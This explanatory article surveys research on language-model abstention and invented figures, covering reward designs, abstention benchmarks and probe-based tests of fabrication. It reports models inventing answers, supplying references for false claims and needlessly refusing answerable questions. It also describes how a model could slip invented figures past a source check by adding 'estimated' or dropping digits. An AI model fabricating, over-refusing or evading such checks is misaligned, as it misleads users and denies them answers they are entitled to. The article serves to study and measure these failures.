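TruthRL gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers than the two-score version, but also 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. It also did well on GSM8K, answering 84.6% of questions correctly and declining only 2.7%. The loss of right answers was larger without search results. When the researchers trained a Qwen model in the same way, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

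TruthRL's scores correspond to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5 or 0.5 points for abstaining, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75.

| Points for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The recommended reward for abstaining is 0, because it gives the largest number of right answers minus wrong ones. But this measure lets one wrong answer cancel one right answer. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the version that earned 0.5 for abstaining would score highest, at 3.1 points per 100 questions, compared with −1.6 for the recommended version. A developer who later wants a different threshold has to train the model again.

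### Rewarding a useful explanation

Abstain-R1 rewards the model for identifying what is missing when a question is unanswerable. It can do this because its unanswerable questions are labeled as such, which TruthRL doesn't require. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for "I don't know" and 1 point if it also gives the right reason. On an answerable one, it earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, and it loses 1 point for "I don't know". It can also earn a point for using the required format.

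Liang and colleagues started with the smallest of their Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned it on examples of good abstentions, and then applied these rewards. They also trained versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No penalty for needless "I don't know" | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
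| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

If 200 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the original model would answer 181 of them and Abstain-R1 would answer 64. Needless refusals would rise from 150 to 163. Without the penalty, the model would answer 35 unanswerable questions but needlessly refuse 290 answerable ones.

Abstain-R1 does no worse than the original model on answerable questions, but it does worse than the version trained without unanswerable ones, which got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, 10.3 percentage points more. Liang and colleagues' claim that the gains in abstention don't reduce performance on answerable questions therefore holds only in comparison with the original model. A developer who is going to train the model anyway should weigh the lost answers against those gains.

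Abstain-R1 declined and correctly identified the problem on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6% for the original model, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini. Asked about East's missing count, a model that identifies the problem would say "the table has no 2023 figure for East" instead of just "I don't know".

### AbstentionBench

The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions in total. Most of the datasets already existed, including SQuAD 2.0 and collections of questions about medical cases and research papers. The researchers made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so that a model can't do well by declining every question.

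It covers six kinds of question that call for abstention. The examples here are about the museum and the library.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many people will visit the museum in 2040? |
| False premise | Why did South's visits rise between 2022 and 2024? |
| Out-of-date knowledge | What does the museum charge today? (asked without a search tool) |
| Subjective | Which branch is the nicest? |
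| Missing context | What was the 2023 total? (with East's count missing) |
| Unclear intent | How many visitors did the museum have? |

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Their main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Across Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average.

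The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. On some problems with missing information, they made up the missing details and then solved the problem.

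Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the rewards are the cause, because this kind of training mostly uses problems with one definite answer. An experiment with Tülu, a series of models published at each stage of training, supports this. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But an earlier stage, fine-tuning on examples, had already made the models worse at detecting missing context, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

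The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, both now old. A small Llama model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its classifications matched human ones on 88% of a sample. Its prompt also included whether the tested model should have abstained, which could have influenced the results. An answer with a clear caveat can count as an abstention, so an estimate labelled as such might count too.

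### Reasoning models in 2026

More recent studies agree that reasoning training can reduce abstention, but suggest that the effect is often small and avoidable. Li and colleagues found that AbstentionBench F1 scores fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics, by 1.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model, 2.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 14.9 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

They then added an earlier training stage in which the model compared two pieces of reasoning and judged which was more trustworthy. With this stage, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.6 points after reinforcement learning, and the smallest model's fell by only 4.9 points. The larger model still abstained on only 51.8% of the questions where it should have.

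Li and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 458 questions with retrieved passages, some of which contradicted each other. When the sources gave no settled answer, the model with the extra stage abstained 35.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% for ordinary reasoning training. The base model abstained 42.1% of the time, but it also declined more of the questions that had an answer. An assistant would face this kind of problem if it found two official counts for the same year.

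*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) found that reasoning models' ability to abstain still lags further behind their ability to answer than it does in the ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models often identified the missing information early, then kept reasoning for at least as long as they did on answerable questions. As the title says, rewarding efficient reasoning improved their abstention.

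It therefore seems that reasoning doesn't have to make abstention worse, and that much depends on what the training rewards. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, but the largest commercial models still have the problem, since the best model in PremiseSQL recognised fewer than half of the flawed questions without a warning.

Newer training methods may at least make abstention easier to measure. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to abstain with a fixed phrase, so a program can count its abstentions without using another model to interpret them.

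### Blocking figures without a source

All of these methods reduce invented figures without ruling them out. The surrounding software can be stricter by requiring the model to attach a source to every figure, such as a table cell or a stored calculation, and blocking any figure without one. This works even if the model is completely confident, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal values. The developer needs records with stable labels and a program that can find every number in an answer.

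The rule also blocks useful answers. An assistant couldn't say that a leap year has 366 days without a record saying so. It couldn't repeat the budget a user had just typed, or estimate the library's 2023 total at 63,000, unless the software accepted the user's message and the estimate's inputs as sources.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 figures, 900 of them with a source. Of the 100 without one, 60 are right and 40 are invented. A rule that withholds figures without a source removes all 100, which is worthwhile if the confidence required to give a figure is above 0.6. If 20 of the figures with a source are wrong, the rule does not remove them.

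Developers can reduce the loss by allowing exceptions, such as numbers in the user's message, standard constants and labelled estimates, but each exception makes the rule easier to evade. If the software accepts any number preceded by the word "estimated", a model can get an invented figure past the rule by adding that word.

The rule also lets through figures with the wrong source attached and claims without digits, so the software still has to compare each sentence with the record.

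If the software deletes a blocked figure, the user may get an incomplete sentence. If it asks the model to rewrite the answer, the model may replace "31,400 visitors" with "tens of thousands of visitors", which is no better supported but contains no digits. A better design has the model search again and, if that fails, gives a fixed reply that names the missing figure and the records searched.

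## Testing whether a system invents figures

Users rarely report an invented figure, because they have no reason to doubt it. To find out how often an assistant invents figures, a developer has to ask it a mix of questions with known answers and questions its records can't answer. Testers call the unanswerable questions *probes*.

### Building the test

For the town library with three branches, "How many visits did West have in 2024?" is a probe about a missing entity, so any number given in answer is invented. "How many unique visitors did North have in 2024?" is a probe about a missing field. The answer key for this second question has to allow "no more than 44,100", because the table supports that limit.

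With real records, a tester can't be as sure that a figure is invented, because the model may know a real library's attendance from training, or the number may be in a document the tester overlooked. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids both problems with a method called RIKER, which starts with the facts and produces the documents from them.

1. A program fills a database with made-up entities and facts about them.
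2. Fixed templates turn the database entries into readable documents, without help from a language model.
3. The program writes questions from the same database, so it already has the right answers.
4. It adds probes about entities that don't appear in any document, and about optional details that a particular document leaves out.

A tester can produce a new set of documents by changing the program's random starting value. New documents are useful because a model may have seen an older test and its answers in its training data.

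Probes should look like the other questions. If every probe names a strange place, a system can do well by declining anything that sounds odd. "How many visits did West have in 2024?" pairs well with "How many visits did North have in 2024?" because only the table shows which one has an answer.

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as an invented answer. These are possible replies to the question about West.

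| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| West had 22,400 visits. | Invented |
| West had tens of thousands of visits. | Invented, although it contains no digits |
| West had about 22,000 visits, but I may be wrong. | Invented, because the hedge gives no basis for the number |
| The table doesn't list a West branch. | Correct abstention |
| The table doesn't list West. If it was as busy as the average branch, it had about 30,000 visits. | Labelled estimate, counted separately |

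A program can easily score the first and fourth replies. A person or a second model has to score the others, and a person should check a sample of the second model's scores.

### Three rates to report together

The *fabrication rate* is the share of probes to which the system gives a specific answer. The *over-abstention rate* is the share of answerable questions that it declines. *Coverage* is the share of all questions, including probes, that it answers.

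Suppose four systems take a test with 100 answerable questions and 100 probes.

| System | Answerable questions answered | Probes answered | Fabrication rate | Over-abstention rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Careful | 90 | 5 | 5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Erratic | 50 | 45 | 45% | 50% | 47.5% |

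A developer who looked only at fabrication would choose the system that declines everything, and one who looked only at over-abstention would choose the system that never declines. The careful and erratic systems have the same coverage, although the erratic one is barely better than chance at distinguishing questions the data can answer from those they can't.

A perfect system would answer exactly half of these questions, so higher coverage isn't always better. A business can still use coverage to plan for how many requests will need a person. For this purpose, the share of probes in the test should match the share of users' questions that are unanswerable.

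None of these rates measures whether the answers are correct. The careful system could give the wrong year's count for all 90 questions it answers and keep the same three percentages, so the tester also has to report how many answerable questions the system answered correctly.

### Why accuracy picks the wrong system

Suppose two systems each take a 100-question test. System A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer 35. A ranking by accuracy puts A first, with 70% against 60%.

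If each error costs 3 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.75, the order changes:

A = 70 − 3 × 30 = −20

B = 60 − 3 × 5 = 45

B scores higher than A whenever the penalty is more than 0.4 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.29. A is therefore the better choice only where a wrong answer does very little harm.

The totals don't show which kinds of errors each system made. Suppose 70 of the questions were answerable and 30 were probes, with no points for declining. A must have answered all 70 answerable questions correctly and invented answers to all 30 probes. B's five errors could all be misread records or all be inventions, so its fabrication rate on the probes could be anywhere from 0% to 17%. The tester has to publish the results for probes separately from those for answerable questions.

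### How often open models fabricate

Roig used RIKER to test 35 openly available models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Each model received documents in its input totaling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens (32,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 English words). Some questions needed one document, others needed a count or sum across several, and the rest were probes. Roig ran each setup eight times at each of four settings, using 172 billion tokens in all.

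At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%. Six other models had rates between 3% and just over 7%, and the median was about 25%. These are best-case results, because Roig chose the settings with the least fabrication for each model. A business that doesn't know the best settings for its model would probably see somewhat higher rates.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
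|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

Fabrication rates were higher at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 for 19 of the 26 models that Roig tested at both lengths. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested had rates above 10%. But these included only two of the seven that had done best at 32,000 tokens, because the others didn't support such long inputs. A model as good as GLM 4.5 might have stayed below 10%, so the result is weaker evidence about long inputs in general than it seems.

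The GLM 4.6 results are still a serious warning against testing only on shorter inputs. A developer who tested the model at 32,000 tokens would find about one invention in 14 probes, but users with longer documents would get about ten in 14. Part of the rise might be because longer inputs also contain more documents, and so more entities that a model could confuse with the missing one, though the study doesn't separate this from the effect of length.

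A model can be good at finding facts and still often invent them. At the settings with its best overall accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B got 89.95% of the single-document questions right but fabricated answers to 53.04% of the probes. GLM 4.5 Air got 91.07% right and fabricated 5.75%. If 800 of every 1,000 questions were answerable, Llama would give about 720 right answers and GLM about 729, so a test without probes would rate them nearly equal. On the 200 unanswerable questions, Llama would invent about 106 answers and GLM about 12.

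Roig concludes that fabrication depends more on how a developer trains a model than on its size. In the Llama 3.1 family, the fabrication rate was 39.98% at 8 billion parameters, 49.50% at 70 billion and 26.51% at 405 billion. Roig calls the smallest and largest models' rates similar, but the largest model's rate is a third lower. Training probably explains the differences between families, but this is a guess from the pattern because the study didn't vary training.

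### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text. At 0, the model always takes the most probable piece, and developers often choose 0 for factual work. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware.

A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 combinations (60%), but the lowest fabrication rate came at a higher temperature in 48 (53%). Roig infers that setting the temperature to 0 can increase fabrication for most models.

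That conclusion is doubtful, because it compares one setting with the best of three others. If temperature made no difference, a temperature of 0 would do best about a quarter of the time, but it did best in 42 of the 90 combinations, or 47%. Unless ties account for this, 0 may be the best single choice for a developer who can't test every setting. The choice probably matters little, since the best settings for Llama 3.1 70B reduced fabrication only from 53.04% to 49.50%.

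Temperature had a much clearer effect on replies that ran to the length limit, which usually means the model was repeating itself. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14.05% of questions at a temperature of 0 and on 2.05% at 1.0. A tester should count these replies separately, because a system that repeats itself until it is cut off has neither invented a figure nor told the user that the figure is missing.

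### How far to trust RIKER

Roig devised the method and works for a company, Kamiwaza AI. No one has yet confirmed the results with a different method. Generative AI drafted most of the paper's text and made its tables, which people then revised and reviewed. Some slips remain. For example, according to the text, 17 of the 35 models fabricated answers to more than 25% of probes, but the detailed results list 20.

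The documents are all in English, and text generated from templates is probably tidier than a real archive, which has footnotes, scanned pages and corrections. Roig tested only open models from 2025 or earlier, and no closed ones such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The probes also cover more than figures, and the published rates don't show whether a model invents a manager's name more or less readily than a revenue figure.

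The main contrast is too large for these problems to explain. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air received the same kinds of documents and probes, and one invented about nine times as many answers as the other.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a developer gives an assistant 100 probes and it declines every one. Its true fabrication rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would decline all 100 about 5% of the time.

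To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean run, let p be the true rate. The chance of passing one probe is 1 − p, so the chance of passing 100 independent probes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of probes.

| Probes, with no inventions | Highest plausible fabrication rate |
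|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the assistant receives 2,000 unanswerable questions a month and invents answers to 3% of them, it gives 60 invented answers a month. Finding one invention in 100 probes instead of none raises the highest plausible rate from 3% to 4.7%.

The shortcut assumes that the probes are independent. A hundred slightly reworded questions about the same missing branch mostly repeat one test. Running one probe eight times shows whether the system is consistent, but it doesn't replace seven new probes. A clean run on missing branches is also weak evidence of how a model handles blank cells, which it may handle much worse.

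Comparing two systems takes even more probes. If both invent answers to 6% of probes, their counts of invented answers on 100 probes each will differ by three or more nearly half the time, and the developer could easily mistake chance for a real difference. Roig found a similar gap when the same Qwen model ran on two servers with the same type of chip. It fabricated 24.01% of answers on one and 21.63% on the other.

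### Questions about public services

The Open Data Institute's study of British government services used CitizenQuery-UK, a test the institute published with its partners in 2026. A program generated the questions, and the researchers compared models' replies with official information on gov.uk.

The models were generally accurate, but their answers varied widely in quality and some were badly wrong. Qwen3-32B, an open model, told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form. That deadline is real but may not apply to the charity, because its legal form determines which return it must file and when.

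Computer Weekly reported that the models rarely admitted not knowing an answer. The Open Data Institute itself says only that they don't always admit it, and gives no rate.

The models attempted every query in CitizenQuery-UK. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the researchers matched each question with an official answer, and a model that knew all the answers would be right never to decline. To measure fabrication, the researchers would have to add questions that have no answer, such as one about the weekly rate of a benefit that doesn't exist. The test does show that the models answered when they should have been less sure, since some of their confident replies were wrong.

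The researchers also tried to make the models' answers shorter, and accuracy fell. Giving the models example answers had a similar effect. A business that asks its assistant for short replies should therefore keep that instruction in its tests, or the test results may be better than what users get.

### Requests that no one can fulfil

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) includes three tasks in which a model should decline. The first is a request for scientific references that support a false claim, for example that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. The second is a question about a famous meeting between two people who were never alive at the same time. The third is a request for more items than exist, such as two continents with the letter "v" in their names.

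They tested 14 models. The table gives the share of prompts that four of them answered instead of declining.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References for a false claim | 48% | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Impossible meetings | 0% | 4% | 0% | 68% |
| Lists with too few items | 39% | 38% | 55% | 33% |
| Average | 29% | 36% | 43% | 59% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average of the 14 models. It declined every question about an impossible meeting but supplied references for nearly half of the false claims. A tester who asked only about the meetings would have concluded that GPT-4 never invents anything. Mistral 7B was the worst of these four on meetings and the best on lists, so the ranking also depends on the type of probe.

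Scoring these prompts requires distinguishing invented answers from real ones that are misused. When GPT-4 gave references for a false claim, the researchers couldn't find about a third of the titles in a large index of academic papers, but the rest matched real papers. GPT-4 should still have declined, since a real paper is unlikely to support a false claim, but giving a misleading reference is a different mistake from inventing one. A model can likewise misuse a real figure by answering a probe about West with East's count.

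The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. A language model judged the replies about meetings, and people agreed with it on only 83% of a sample. None of the three tasks involves records. The list task is closest to a question about figures, because the model has to detect that the number in the request is too high.

### AA-Omniscience

Developers more often quote scores from large public benchmarks, but a high score may have little to do with how well a system uses records. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests how well models answer factual questions from memory on subjects such as business, health, law and software. Models can decline to answer, and the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

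Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. For Fable 5.1, 22% of responses were wrong and 32% weren't fully correct, so its rate is about 69%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. A user who wants to know how often the model is wrong overall needs the 22% figure.

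Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its share of right answers and w is its share of wrong ones:

a − w = 0.54

w = 0.11 × (1 − a)

Solving these gives about 59% right and 5% wrong for Carbon; the rest are partial answers or refusals. Carbon is a real example of system B, and Fable 5.1 of system A. Fable 5.1 gets more answers right, but with a penalty of 3 points per error it would score about 2, compared with 45 for Carbon.

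Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its overall score isn't among the three highest. The same equations imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It would suit someone who much prefers no answer to a wrong one.

The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they haven't become worse. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that training on the public questions hasn't raised scores much.

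*AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the original version of the benchmark, agrees with Kalai and colleagues that tests based on accuracy probably contribute to hallucination. The benchmark addresses that problem directly, but it can't show whether a model that declines to answer when it can't recall a fact will also decline when a table has a blank cell.

### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA Verified is more relevant to figures because about two in five of its questions ask for one. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, 19% of the 1,000 questions have a number as the answer and 22% have a date. Google built the test from SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which o4-mini guessed at almost everything. Google's paper, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), says that some of the original answers were wrong and that the questions drew on too narrow a range of sources.

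Google's official score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of its attempted answers that are right. This kind of average stays close to the lower number. System B would narrowly beat system A, by 72.7 to 70.0. A model can still raise its score by guessing when it has a fair chance of being right.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, counts only right answers. Since 27 August 2026 it has also told models to guess, with an instruction that includes "There's no penalty for being wrong". Before then, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested with the new instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to less than 1%.

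The change makes sense for Epoch AI, which wants to compare how much models know. But its scores no longer measure whether a model would normally decline to answer, and a model may score high because it guesses well. Kalai and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-5-mini to guess, so a user who writes "just give me your best guess" might also unknowingly stop a model from abstaining. A developer could test this by adding that sentence to some of the probes.

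### FACTS

The FACTS benchmark, which Google announced in December 2025, includes records. Its four parts test answers from memory, answers that need a web search, answers about images, and answers based on a supplied document. The overall score is the average of the four parts' scores.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the models in its announcement, 68.8%. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made 55% fewer errors on the search questions and 35% fewer on the memory questions. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, so these results are a poor guide to the current leaders.

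The part with supplied documents matters most to someone who wants figures from records, although it covers every kind of claim, not just numbers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on it, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. Each score had a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference is probably real. Gemini 3 Pro had the higher overall score, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked the model that was worse at keeping to a document.
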